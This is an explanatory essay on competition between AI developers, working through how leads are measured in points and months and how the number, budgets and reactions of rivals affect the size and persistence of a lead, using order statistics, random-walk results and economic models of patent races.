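# Races between AI developers: how the number of rivals affects who leads and by how much

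## What is a lead, and how is it measured?

Several companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The best known in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Politicians, journalists and many of the people building AI call this competition a race. The developers together are the field. The best of them is the leader, the second best is the runner-up, and the lead is the distance between those two.

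The size of a lead and how long one developer holds it are separate questions, though people often answer one when asked about the other. Leads often shrink as more developers join, because each newcomer could become a close second, but one developer can still be clearly ahead in a crowded field. A developer can also hold a small lead for years.

### What the developers compete for

People who talk about an AI race mix up several goals. The most obvious is to have the most capable model, the one that does best across a wide range of tests. A company with shareholders may care more about customers. Other people mean building the first system that can do something decisive, such as automating AI research. The most extreme goal is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Official documents do not always separate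 these goals. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the AI Action Plan, in which the White House promises economic and military benefits to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem". The size of an ecosystem depends at least as much on how many people build on a country's AI as on how capable the AI is.

A developer can lead in one respect and trail in another. Arbel and Tokson note that users care about price, speed and reliability as well as capability, so the company with the second-best model may have the most customers. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, models two competing economies and separately tracks gaps in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it and their hardware. A gap in one can add to a gap in another, since better technology encourages wider use, which brings experience that improves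 the technology. The word "lead" on its own usually means a lead in capability.

Prizes also differ in whether there is a finish line. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied two players competing for a single prize, all of which goes to whoever crosses a fixed line first. The standard example is a patent race, in which "how close the loser comes does not matter" (Rasmusen, 1989, *A Theory of Rivalry*). A company that finishes one day before its rival wins the same patent as one that finishes a year before.

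Some models of races have no finish line. In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, and measures the lead as the number of innovations one firm has made minus the number the other has made. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), each of two firms earns a stream of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A lead therefore raises a firm's profit for as long as it lasts, and a bigger lead raises it more. In a race with a finish line, a lead during the race is valuable only because it improves the firm's odds of finishing first.

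Competition in AI so far looks like the endless kind. Arbel and Tokson contrast it with the space race, which had a finish line in the Moon landing. They consider one possible exception, AI that improves itself so quickly that the leader's advantage compounds, but they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on pauses in AI development, does include a finish line in its main model, where the danger from two rival countries ends once either has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this an assumption and also runs a version without it. Nobody knows whether such a line exists or where it is, so it seems safest to treat the competition as endless while allowing that it may not be.

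Some writers object to calling AI development a race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that many people are building AI as fast as they can, but doubts that speed is their best move, even on selfish grounds. The title compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Whether AI development is a race matters because people cite the race both to excuse risks they impose on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, while the risk of disaster is small compared with the profits, each firm does best to press on whatever its rival does, which is a race in Grace's sense. Once the risk is large, each firm prefers to stop if the other stops too. If Grace is right, a lead may be worth much less than the developers think, but it still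 makes sense to ask who leads and by how much.

### Points and months

A capability lead is a lead in performance, such as points on a test or on an index that combines many tests. A time lead is a lead in months: how long the runner-up needs to reach the leader's present level. A division converts one into the other:

time lead ≈ capability lead ÷ runner-up's rate of progress

Suppose developer A scores 120 on some index, developer B scores 110, and B gains 20 points a year. B will take six months to reach 120, so A's capability lead of 10 points is a time lead of six months. If B gained only 10 points a year, the same capability lead would be a time lead of one year. A's own speed does not affect the current time lead, because that is how long B needs to reach A's present level. A's speed does affect later leads. If A also gains 20 points a year, A will be at 130 when B reaches 120, and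 the lead will still be 10 points, or six months.

The capability lead can grow while the time lead stays the same. If both developers double their speed to 40 points a year and B stays exactly six months behind, A's capability lead grows from 10 points to 20, but its time lead is still six months. Whether A is pulling away therefore depends on which lead is measured.

A lead measured in months does not depend on the scale that the builders of an index choose. If they stretched the scale so that every difference in scores doubled, A's capability lead and B's yearly gain would both double, and the time lead would still be six months. This makes time leads easier to compare across different tests, or between AI and other technologies. The idea is an old one in statistics. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, recommends comparing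 any two series horizontally, by the time that separates them at a given level. However, a figure in months does not show whether the leader's model can do anything important that the runner-up's cannot, so the test results are still needed.

### Looking back and looking ahead

A time lead is a forecast, because it depends on how fast the runner-up will move. Many published figures instead measure how long ago the leader passed the runner-up's current level. Gan calls this the calendar lag and distinguishes it from the catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could stop work and still be ahead.

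While A and B both advance at a steady 20 points a year, A's lead is six months whether measured backward or forward. A reached B's current score of 110 six months ago, and B will reach A's current score of 120 six months from now. The two measures differ when progress changes speed. B needs only three months to reach 120 if it gains 40 points a year from today, and twelve if it slows to 10 points a year. The backward-looking lag is six months in every case because it depends only on past progress. When the runner-up is accelerating, the lag therefore overstates how long it will take to reach the leader's current score.

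B's speed may also depend on A. Say that of B's 20 points a year only 4 come from B's own research, and the other 16 from ideas that B picks up from A. In Gan's model this borrowing closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it dries up as the gap closes. If A keeps moving, B keeps pace and reaches 120 in six months as before. If A stops, B loses its source. Six months later B is still about 3 points short and is gaining only 9 points a year. For a gap G, own research at speed a and a borrowing rate δ, Gan's simplest version gives

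catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is 10 points, a is 4 points a year and δ is 1.6 a year (because 1.6 × 10 = 16), so the catch-up time is one year, twice the lag. Gan's own calibration is similar. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts, and at the outset it gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. The six and 12 months are judgments taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81 percent follows from them. None of these numbers is a measurement of real countries, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

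Growth in computing power has the opposite effect. Gan imagines that both countries pause their work on capability while their stocks of chips keep growing, and calculates how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed. The calendar lags in the table follow from the definition, since the time since the leader passed the follower's level keeps increasing during the pause.

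| Months into the pause | Capability lead | Calendar lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as at the start | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | as at the start | 18 | 8.6 |
| 24 | as at the start | 30 | 5.7 |

After two years of the pause, the lag is five times as long, the catch-up time is less than half as long, and the scores have not changed. Catch-up time also depends on the follower's resources. At the start of the pause, a follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

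A lag measured from test scores also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. The research group Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models available. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months, and the gap on Epoch AI's index averaged 8 points. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older model's, the lag would be six months. The rate for converting points into months is therefore 24 points a year under the first rule and 16 under the second.

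The timing of releases adds noise to this measure. Models come out only a few times a year, so the measured lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops at once. This is one reason a single measurement can be unreliable. Epoch AI has put the lag of Chinese models behind American ones at anywhere from four to 14 months since 2023. The index also covers only models with enough public test results, and Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their best models. If two companies both hold models back, the measured lag between them could be too large or too small.

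### Size, spread and duration

A lead compares only the top two developers. The spread of the field is the distance from first to last, and one field can be closer than another by lead but not by spread. If five developers score 120, 118, 90, 85 and 80, the lead is 2 points and the spread is 40. If they score 120, 110, 109, 108 and 107, the lead is 10 points but the spread is only 13.

If a sixth developer joins and scores 100, neither lead changes. If it scores 119, both leads fall to one point. If it scores 130, it leads by 10 points in either field, which is five times the old lead in the first. A newcomer changes the lead only if it beats the current runner-up, and it increases the lead only if it beats the old leader by more than the old lead.

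The size of a lead doesn't show how long the same developer has held it. A might lead B by 10 points for two years, or A and B might take turns, with each new model landing 10 points above the other's. A graph of the size of the lead would look almost the same in both cases. Rasmusen, borrowing terms from the economist John Vickers, calls it "increasing dominance" when the leader tries harder and tends to stay in front, and "action-reaction" when the follower tries harder and the lead tends to alternate. Arbel and Tokson observe that AI companies swap places on the leaderboards every month, which is evidence of how long leads last, but those leads could be large or tiny. In one of Gan's simulations, by contrast, the leader puts only 0.85 percent of its computing power into capability research. It stays ahead until it finishes, but by then its catch-up time has shrunk to almost nothing.

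The number of developers can affect who leads and by how much in three ways. First, developers differ in ability and luck. When more of them try, the best and second-best results both tend to rise, and the lead grows only if the best rises more. Second, developers may respond to a rival's position by increasing their effort (a speed-up) or reducing it (a slack-off). Third, ideas spread. Every developer can use what one company publishes or loses when an employee leaves, unless the company manages to keep the idea to itself (hoarding). The simplest case to analyze is one in which developers neither react to nor learn from one another, so that only ability and luck matter.

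## If rivals do not react to one another, how far ahead is the leader?

Suppose each developer builds one model, and the model's score depends partly on luck. Because the developers ignore one another, each score is an independent draw from a distribution, which describes how likely each possible score is. Suppose also that every developer draws from the same distribution, so nobody has a better team or more money. The leader is then the developer with the highest score.

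Luck alone produces a lead. The average size of that lead depends on the number of developers, n, and often more on the shape of the distribution of their results.

### The gap between best and second best

Pick any score x. It lies between the runner-up and the leader when exactly one developer scores above x and all the others score below it. If F(x) is the chance that a developer scores below x, this happens with probability n × (1 − F(x)) × F(x)^(n−1). Adding up these probabilities over all possible scores gives the average lead:

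average lead = ∫ n (1 − F(x)) F(x)^(n−1) dx

In a uniform distribution of width 1, every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then F(x) = x, and the integral equals 1/(n + 1). The n scores cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, so on average the lead is no bigger than any other gap. The average lead is a third of a point with two developers and about a hundredth with 100. The scores bunch together near the top because nobody can score above 1. A test with a maximum mark of 100 percent has the same effect once several models approach it.

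The exponential distribution has no such ceiling. If its mean is 1, the chance of scoring above x is e^(−x), so each extra point is equally hard to get. If a bar rises from zero and developers drop out when it passes their scores, it rises by 1/k on average while k developers remain. The average gap between second and third place (k = 2) is therefore half a point, and the average lead (k = 1) is a full point, however many developers started. Extra rivals raise the winning score, from an average of 1.5 with two developers to 2.9 with ten, but they raise the second-best score by just as much.

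The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the usual assumption when many small influences add up. Its upper tail, which determines how rare exceptional results are, thins out faster than the exponential's, so the average lead shrinks as developers join. It shrinks very slowly: with n developers, the lead is roughly 1/√(2 ln n) standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores vary.

In a Pareto distribution, the tail thins out so slowly that the lead grows with n. In the version in the table, a developer has a 1/x² chance of scoring above x, so doubling x divides that chance by only four. The average lead then grows roughly as √n.

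| Distribution of scores | Lead, n = 2 | Lead, n = 5 | Lead, n = 10 | Lead, n = 100 | Second to third, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, width 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pareto, chance 1/x² | 1.33 | 2.03 | 2.84 | 8.87 | 0.71 |

The rows use different units, so numbers can be compared only within a row. Suppose that scores on some AI index follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two developers would be 11 points apart on average. With ten developers the average lead would be 5 points, and with 100 it would still be almost 4. With ten, the runner-up would be 3.5 points ahead of third place, so the leader would stand out only a little. With Pareto scores the leader would stand out much more, because the lead is four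 times the gap between second and third.

The shape of the distribution depends partly on the test's scale. If raw scores follow a Pareto distribution, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution. If an index reported logarithms instead of raw scores, the average lead would no longer grow with the number of developers, even though the models would be the same. Measuring the lead in months determines which scale to use. If every developer's raw score doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises steadily, so the time lead is proportional to the gap in logarithms. The capability lead in raw points would then grow with the number of developers, while the average time lead would stay the same.

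These are all averages, and individual leads vary a lot. With exponential scores, one lead in ten is smaller than 0.11 and one in ten is larger than 2.3, whatever the number of developers. A single lead is therefore weak evidence of how many developers are competing.

### Why the hundredth rival hardly matters

Economists have found the same gap while studying prices. In *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016) asked how large a markup, meaning price minus production cost, firms can charge when many sell similar goods. In their main model, n identical firms first set prices. A buyer then forms a random liking for each firm's product and buys the one for which liking minus price is highest.

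If consumers' tastes for the firms' products follow a normal distribution, going from ten firms to 1,000 only about halves the markup. Even with a million firms, the markup would be about a third of what it is with ten. In the textbook Cournot model of competition, the markup is inversely proportional to the number of firms, so with 1,000 firms it would be a hundredth of what it is with ten. With normal draws, the leading AI developer's lead shrinks about as slowly as the markup, from 0.54 standard deviations with ten developers to about 0.29 with 1,000.

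Gabaix and colleagues point out that the chance of a new draw beating the best of n draws is about 1/(n + 1), and the chance of it beating the second best is about 2/(n + 1). With ten developers, the leader is typically around the top 9 percent of possible scores and the runner-up around the top 18 percent. With 1,000 developers, they are around the top 0.1 and 0.2 percent. However many developers there are, the leader's score is about twice as rare as the runner-up's, so the lead is roughly the number of extra points needed to make a score twice as rare. That number is the same at every level if scores are exponential, but at higher levels it gets slightly smaller if they are normal and larger if they are Pareto.

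The markup and the lead are not always equal, however. In a variant of the model, firms learn the buyer's likings before they set prices. The best firm then charges exactly the gap between the best liking and the second best, since the buyer would leave if it charged more. In the main model, firms have to choose prices without knowing who will come out on top, and the markup is only proportional to the average gap once n is large. For large n,

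markup ÷ average lead ≈ 1 / [Γ(1 − γ) × Γ(2 + γ)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, and γ is the tail index, which measures how fat the tail is. The index is 0 for normal and exponential draws and −1 for uniform ones. In all three cases the ratio is 1, so the markup and the lead are nearly equal in a large market. For the Pareto distribution in the table, γ is 0.5 and the markup is 42 percent of the lead. The two can also differ when there are few firms. With two firms and normal likings, the markup is 1.77 standard deviations and the average lead is 1.13.

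In a large field, increasing the number of firms by 1 percent changes both the markup and the lead by about γ percent, where γ is the tail index. The lead falls by about 1 percent with uniform draws, rises by about half a percent with the Pareto draws in the table, and hardly changes with normal draws.

Most of the effect of competition therefore comes from the first few rivals. The normal lead halves as the number of developers rises from two to ten, but does not halve again until there are well over 1,000. Gabaix and colleagues cite evidence of a similar pattern in prices. In a 1991 study of US firms by Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, markups fell quickly as the number of competitors rose to three, then levelled off. Those were small markets, and prices are at best indirect evidence about leads. The model also assumes that all the firms are equally good, which is clearly not true of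 AI developers.

### A race to finish first

In a race with a finish line, developers differ in when they finish rather than in how high they score. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, studied a race in which each firm finishes at a random time and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm has a constant hazard, so its chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long it has been working. In Loury's model, firms set their hazard by choosing how much to spend. With spending fixed, every developer has the same hazard λ and would take 1/λ years on average if it worked alone.

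Because hazards add up, the chance that someone finishes in a given month is n times as high with n developers as with one, so the first finishes after 1/(nλ) years on average. The remaining n − 1 developers are then no closer to finishing than when they began, because their hazard has not changed. The second finishes 1/((n − 1)λ) years after the first on average, and this gap is the time lead.

Suppose each developer would need ten years on average to finish. With two developers, the first finishes after five years, and its rival needs another ten. With ten developers, the first finishes after one year and the second about 13 months later. Extra rivals shrink this lead much faster than a lead in normally distributed scores.

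It seems unrealistic that a developer could finish on its first day, or that years of work would bring it no closer. A simple correction is to assume that every developer needs a minimum amount of time, perhaps because it has to build data centers first. The right-hand columns of the table assume a minimum of eight years plus a random delay averaging two years, so the average total is still ten years.

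| Developers | First finishes, no minimum | Lead, no minimum | First finishes, 8-year minimum | Lead, 8-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 9 years | 2 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 13 months | 8.2 years | 2.7 months |

With the minimum, every lead is a fifth as long, because the developers' schedules differ only in their random part. Going from two developers to ten also brings the first success forward by less than ten months, compared with four years without a minimum. If the minimum were instead added to the original ten-year average, it would delay every developer equally and leave the lead unchanged.

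The lead shrinks quickly in both versions because there is an earliest possible date and finishing times cluster just after it, much as uniform scores cluster just below their maximum. If finishing times instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year, the normal row of the first table would give the leads in years. The lead would be about six and a half months with ten developers and about four months with 100. The size of the lead therefore depends a good deal on whether a lucky developer could finish far earlier than everyone else or some bottleneck holds them all back until about the same date.

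### How long does the same developer lead?

Suppose that, instead of making only one attempt, each developer releases a new model every year, and each model's score is a fresh draw. With n equal developers, the current leader has a 1/n chance of leading the next generation, the same as any other developer. With ten developers, the lead therefore changes hands nine times out of ten. If the scores are exponentially distributed, the average lead is as large with ten developers as with two, even though the leader changes more often.

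Real developers build on their earlier models, so their progress accumulates. The simplest model of this is a random walk, in which each developer adds a new random amount of progress to its total every period. If the amounts have a standard deviation of 1, a developer's total after t periods has a standard deviation of √t. The average lead is √t times the figure in the normal row of the first table. For ten developers who start level, it is 0.54 after one period and 5.4 after 100. Average progress per period does not affect the capability lead, because it raises every total equally.

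In a random walk, the lead seldom changes once a gap has opened. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, tested this on 40,747 games of basketball, American football and ice hockey. If two teams are equally good and scoring is random, the number of times they draw level grows with the square root of the number of scoring events, so a game four times as long has only twice as many lead changes. The model predicts about 10.2 lead changes per professional basketball game, after correcting for the fact that a team loses the ball when it scores, and the actual average was 9.4.

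When two equal teams play, the least likely outcome is that each leads for half the game. The share of time that one team leads follows the arcsine law, under which shares near zero and 100 percent are the most likely. By this law, one of the two teams leads for at least 90 percent of the time in about 41 percent of games. In one game, the Denver Nuggets led the Chicago Bulls for 2,601 of 2,880 seconds and won by a single point. A developer that has led for years could likewise just have been lucky early on.

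Clauset and colleagues also calculate how likely a lead is to last. In basketball, a lead of 18 points at half-time and a lead of 10 points with just under eight minutes left each have a 90 percent chance of lasting to the end. A lead has to be twice as large to be equally likely to last four times as long. The same formula works for AI developers if their progress is a random walk. Suppose developer A is 10 points ahead of developer B, and each developer's progress has a standard deviation of 5 points per period. The chance that B has never caught up is about 84 percent after one period, 52 percent after four and 28 percent after 16.

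If AI development has no finish line, the leader may have to stay ahead indefinitely. *Infinite System of Random Walkers* (2020) notes that with two random walkers, the one behind is certain to catch the leader eventually, and the two keep swapping places forever. But catching up can take so long that the average wait is infinite.

More rivals make it harder to stay in front. In *Ordering of Random Walks*, ben-Avraham, Johnson and colleagues calculated the chance that the initial leader has never lost the lead by time t. In the long run, this chance falls in proportion to t^(−1/2) with two walkers, t^(−3/4) with three and about t^(−0.91) with four. Making the race four times as long therefore cuts the chance to 50 percent of its earlier value with two walkers, 35 percent with three and 28 percent with four. In large fields, another rival makes little difference. The magnitude of the exponent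 approaches ¼ × ln(4n) for n walkers, so doubling the field from 100 to 200 raises it only from about 1.50 to 1.67.

More rivals make the leader less likely to keep its place, but they also lengthen the wait for any particular developer that starts behind. The chance that a given follower has never led falls with time t as t^(−1/2) with two walkers and t^(−3/8) with three. With four, it falls roughly as t^(−0.31), according to *Ordering statistics of 4 random walkers on the line* (Helenbrook and ben-Avraham, 2018). If the race runs four times as long, this chance falls to 50 percent of its earlier value with two walkers, but only to 65 percent with four.

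A random walk can go backward, but a developer whose new model disappoints can keep offering the old one. *Maxima of Two Random Walks* (Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Randon-Furling, 2016) therefore offers a useful comparison, because it ranks two walkers by the best position each has reached so far. Lead changes are much rarer under this ranking than when walkers are ranked by current position. Their average number grows as (1/π) × ln t, where t is the length of the race, so a race must last about 23 times as long to add one more lead change on average. This holds for any symmetric distribution of steps, even one with very fat tails.

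Arbel and Tokson observed monthly lead changes on AI leaderboards, which is far more frequent than this model would suggest. Perhaps each generation of models depends less on the previous one than it seems to, or perhaps trailing developers tend to catch up. In basketball, the losing team scores slightly faster on average, by an amount proportional to its deficit, so leads grow less than they otherwise would. Ideas that spread from leaders to followers could have the same effect in AI.

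### When developers are not equal

A rich developer can afford more attempts than a poor one. Suppose every attempt is a draw from the same distribution and each developer keeps only its best result. A developer that makes half the attempts then has a 50 percent chance of leading, however many rivals share the other half. When it leads, it also tends to lead by more than a developer with fewer attempts would, because the lead is the distance to the best rival attempt, and the second-best attempt overall may be its own.

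The easiest way to work out the average lead is to compare the best score with and without each developer. Removing the leader lowers the best score to the runner-up's, a drop equal to the lead, while removing any other developer leaves the best score unchanged. The average lead is therefore the sum, over all developers, of the average drop in the best score when that developer is removed. *The simple algebra of surplus in private values open auctions* (Froeb, Mares and colleagues, 2018) uses differences between ranked values to calculate what bidders gain in an auction, without requiring the bidders to be equal or their valuations to be independent.

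There is a short formula if each score follows an extreme-value distribution, which resembles a bell curve with an exponential upper tail. The best of several such draws follows the same kind of distribution, only shifted upward, so a large budget simply moves a developer's whole distribution up. If developer i leads with probability pᵢ, then

average lead = −0.78 × Σ ln(1 − pᵢ)

where the unit is the standard deviation of a single draw. The table applies this formula to four fields.

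| Field | Share of attempts | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal developers | 50% each | 1.08 |
| Ten equal developers | 10% each | 0.82 |
| Two strong and eight weak developers | 48% each; 0.5% each | 1.05 |
| One dominant and nine weak developers | 90%; 1.1% each | 1.87 |

Adding eight weak developers to a contest between two strong ones reduces the average lead by only 3 percent, whereas adding eight developers as strong as the first two would reduce it by 24 percent. The field of ten with one dominant developer has an average lead more than twice as large as that of ten equals. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the lead unless one also knows how many have a serious chance of coming first.

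Stronger competitors also tend to win by more. In *Mergers Among Asymmetric Bidders*, Froeb, Tschantz and Crooke (1998) studied auctions in which bidders with unequal prospects draw their valuations from extreme-value distributions and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders with higher values win more often and get better prices, which means they beat the second-highest bid by more when they win. In the field of two strong and eight weak developers, a strong developer leads by 1.06 standard deviations on average when it comes first, compared with 0.78 for a weak one.

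The same is true of races to a finish line. In Loury's model, a developer's chance of finishing first is its share of the total hazard. A developer can raise its hazard by spending more, but beyond some point each extra dollar adds less, so a developer with ten times the budget may have much less than ten times the chance. Suppose two developers would each need ten years on average and eight others would each need 1,000. On average, the first success comes after 4.8 years and the second about nine years later, compared with a lead of 13 months when all ten developers were equally fast.

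When progress accumulates, even a small difference in average speed eventually outweighs luck. The gap due to luck grows with the square root of time, while the gap due to speed grows in proportion to time. If A gains 2 points more than B per period on average, and each developer's progress has a standard deviation of 5 points per period, luck matters more for about the first 12 periods. After that, A's greater speed matters more, and lead changes become increasingly unlikely. Clauset and colleagues estimate that luck and differences in team strength matter about equally in a typical professional basketball game. In college football, small leads are much safer than their model of equal teams predicts, which they suggest may be because the teams differ more in strength.

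A late start can be as big a handicap as a small budget. *Infinite System of Random Walkers* describes an endless line of walkers who move randomly by the same rules but start evenly spaced, one behind another. When k is large, the walker who starts in position k has a chance of about 0.135 / (k × √(ln k)) of taking the lead at any point, even with unlimited time. For the walker who starts in 100th place, the chance is about one in 1,600.

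## Why would a developer speed up or slack off because of its rivals?

Luck and unequal budgets can produce a lead even when developers ignore one another, but real developers watch their rivals closely. A company that falls behind may hire more researchers and rent more chips, or it may decide that it cannot catch up and spend its money elsewhere. The leader may work harder to protect its lead, or relax because it is ahead. Economists have modelled these choices since the late 1970s, mostly for two firms competing for a patent. They have reached different conclusions about who works harder, usually because their models differ in one or two assumptions.

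A developer that spends more as it approaches its goal may be doing what it would have done without rivals. In *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) studied a firm that has no competitors and earns nothing until its project is complete. If the firm prefers money now to money later, it does best to start slowly and spend more as it nears completion.

### Does the leader have more to gain or more to lose?

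A developer's incentive to do research is the difference between what it would earn after a success and what it would earn without one. A leader already earns profits from its current product, and a better product would partly replace them. Economists call this the replacement effect, after a 1962 argument by Kenneth Arrow. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) applies it to a race between an incumbent, which already sells a product, and a challenger, which does not. If the invention is so good that the winner takes the whole market, the incumbent works more slowly than the challenger, because it keeps its current profits until somebody wins and so loses less from delay.

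Suppose two developers are racing for a prize worth $1 billion. A developer working at rate x would finish after 1/x years on average, and it spends x²/2 billion dollars a year until somebody wins. If neither earns anything in the meantime, both do best to work at a rate of 0.67. If one of them, the incumbent, earns $200 million a year until the race ends, its best rate falls to 0.48. The challenger's best rate also falls, but only to 0.61, because its rival is working more slowly. The incumbent's chance of winning drops from 50 to 44 percent. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) shows that with more challengers, the incumbent's chance is below 1/n, where n is the number of firms including the incumbent.

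Richard Gilbert and David Newbery had reached the opposite conclusion in 1982. In their model, the incumbent has more to lose than the challenger has to gain. Suppose a monopolist earns $36 million and two competing firms would earn $16 million each, the ratio in a standard textbook market. A challenger would pay up to $16 million for a patent that let it enter. The incumbent would pay up to $20 million to keep the challenger out, because its profit would otherwise fall from $36 million to $16 million. The incumbent therefore outbids the challenger and remains a monopolist, which is called pre-emption.

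Part of the difference comes from the size of the invention. If it is good enough to drive the old product off the market, the winner earns $36 million and the loser nothing, whichever firm wins. Both firms then have the same amount at stake, so only the replacement effect makes their incentives differ. Reinganum attributed the rest of the difference to uncertainty, since Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the highest bidder is certain to get the patent. Vickers thinks the order of moves explains much of it. In Reinganum's model both firms choose at the same time, but an incumbent that could commit first to a large research program might deter a challenger even if the research were uncertain to succeed.

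Pre-emption also fails easily when there are several ways into the market. If either of two patents would let the challenger in, the incumbent would have to outbid it for both, spending $32 million to protect $20 million. AI developers are in much the same position, since nobody has a patent on building capable models and there are many ways to build one. The replacement effect is easier to recognize among AI developers. Google makes much of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could draw users away from them. A start-up has no such business to protect. However, if a rival will probably release a better product soon anyway, Google cannot prolong its old profits much by going slowly, so the replacement effect is weaker when there are many rivals.

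### A race of two steps

In these models each developer chooses its effort once, but in a longer race it can change pace as it gets ahead or falls behind. Vickers solved a small race of this kind, using the same costs as in the example above. Developers A and B compete for $1 billion, which goes to the first to complete two steps. A developer working at rate x takes 1/x years on average to complete a step and spends x²/2 billion dollars a year. Each developer can see the other's progress, and a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar today.

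The value of a position is a developer's average winnings from there on, minus its average future costs. With these costs, the best rate of work has a simple formula:

rate = value after completing the next step − value now

We can solve the race by starting at the end. Suppose two developers each have one step left and work at rate x. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning. The race lasts another 1/(2x) years on average, so each expects to spend x/4. The position is therefore worth ½ − x/4, in billions of dollars. The next step brings the full prize of 1, so a developer gains 1 − (½ − x/4) by finishing. Setting x equal to this gain gives x = 2/3, and the position is worth 1/3.

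Now suppose A has one step left and B has two. If A succeeds next, A gets 1 and B gets nothing. If B succeeds next, they are level and each has a position worth 1/3. Call their rates a and b. Then

A's value = (a + b/3 − a²/2) ÷ (a + b)

B's value = (b/3 − b²/2) ÷ (a + b)

The formula for the best rate gives two more equations, a = 1 − A's value and b = 1/3 − B's value. Solving all four equations gives a = 0.38 and b = 0.25, with values of 0.62 for A and 0.08 for B.

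At the start, the first success puts one developer in the position worth 0.62 and the other in the position worth 0.08. By the same reasoning as for the last step, the starting position is worth (0.62 + 0.08)/2 − x/4. Setting x equal to 0.62 minus that value gives x = 0.36.

| Position | Rate of work | Spending per year | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two steps left | 0.36 | $64 million | $262 million |
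| Ahead, one step left against two | 0.38 | $72 million | $621 million |
| Behind, two steps left against one | 0.25 | $31 million | $83 million |
| Level, one step left | 0.67 | $222 million | $333 million |

When one developer completes the first step, it hardly speeds up, but its rival slows down by 30 percent. The leader then has a 60 percent chance of completing the next step first. If it doesn't, it still has a 50 percent chance in the final step, so it wins about 80 percent of the time overall. If the follower catches up, the leader works 76 percent faster than before, and the follower works more than two and a half times as fast.

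Effort peaks when the two developers are level near the end, because the next success then adds the most to the value of a developer's position. A leader whose position is already worth $621 million can gain only $379 million more. The follower's next step would only bring it level, a position worth $333 million. When both have one step left, success raises the value of a developer's position from $333 million to $1 billion, a gain of $667 million.

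Being close to the finish also raises effort, but having a rival nearby can matter more. In a three-step race, a developer with one step left works at an effort level of 0.67 if its rival also has one step left, 0.38 if the rival has two, and 0.17 if the rival has three. A developer with two steps left and a rival one step behind works at 0.31, which is harder than the 0.17 of a developer with one step left and a rival two steps behind.

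The two rivals in the two-step race together spend about $476 million on average, almost half the prize. Rivalry causes all of this spending. A developer with no rivals and nothing to lose by waiting would work as slowly as it could, because slow work is cheaper. If developers valued early success for its own sake, they would make some of this effort even without rivals.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a race where only the gap between the two matters. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In Vickers's version, as in a tug-of-war, the first firm to get a set number of steps ahead wins. The firms' combined effort falls by 25 percent when one is a step ahead, 69 percent at two steps and 93 percent at three. Economists call the follower's loss of effort the discouragement effect. *Racing Under Uncertainty*,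 a later version that allows unequal players, also produces this effect. But Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found little sign of it in a laboratory experiment.

### When the follower gives up

Discouragement can be much stronger than in the two-step race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues describe a race in which a head start of one day can be enough to drive a rival out. A firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, which it gains only by spending time on the project. A single firm would make a profit, but if two firms carried on to the end, each would lose money on average.

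The firm that starts first will also be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even against a competitor. Its rival would still expect a loss at that point and would quit. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the later firm never enters, even if its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as the leader's.

A follower has a reason to compete if it can jump ahead. It may be able to do so when the work is divided into stages that depend on luck. A firm with less experience may complete the first stage before its rival, and the rival may then quit. A follower can also overtake the leader if the leader learns of its progress too late to respond. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, the follower again stays out as this delay shrinks toward zero.

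A discouraged rival also makes it safer for the leader to slack off. In the 1985 model by Harris and Vickers, which leaves out luck, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor. Any effect of competition on the winner comes in the first stage. A lead can therefore be large because the follower stopped trying, even though the leader is making no unusual effort.

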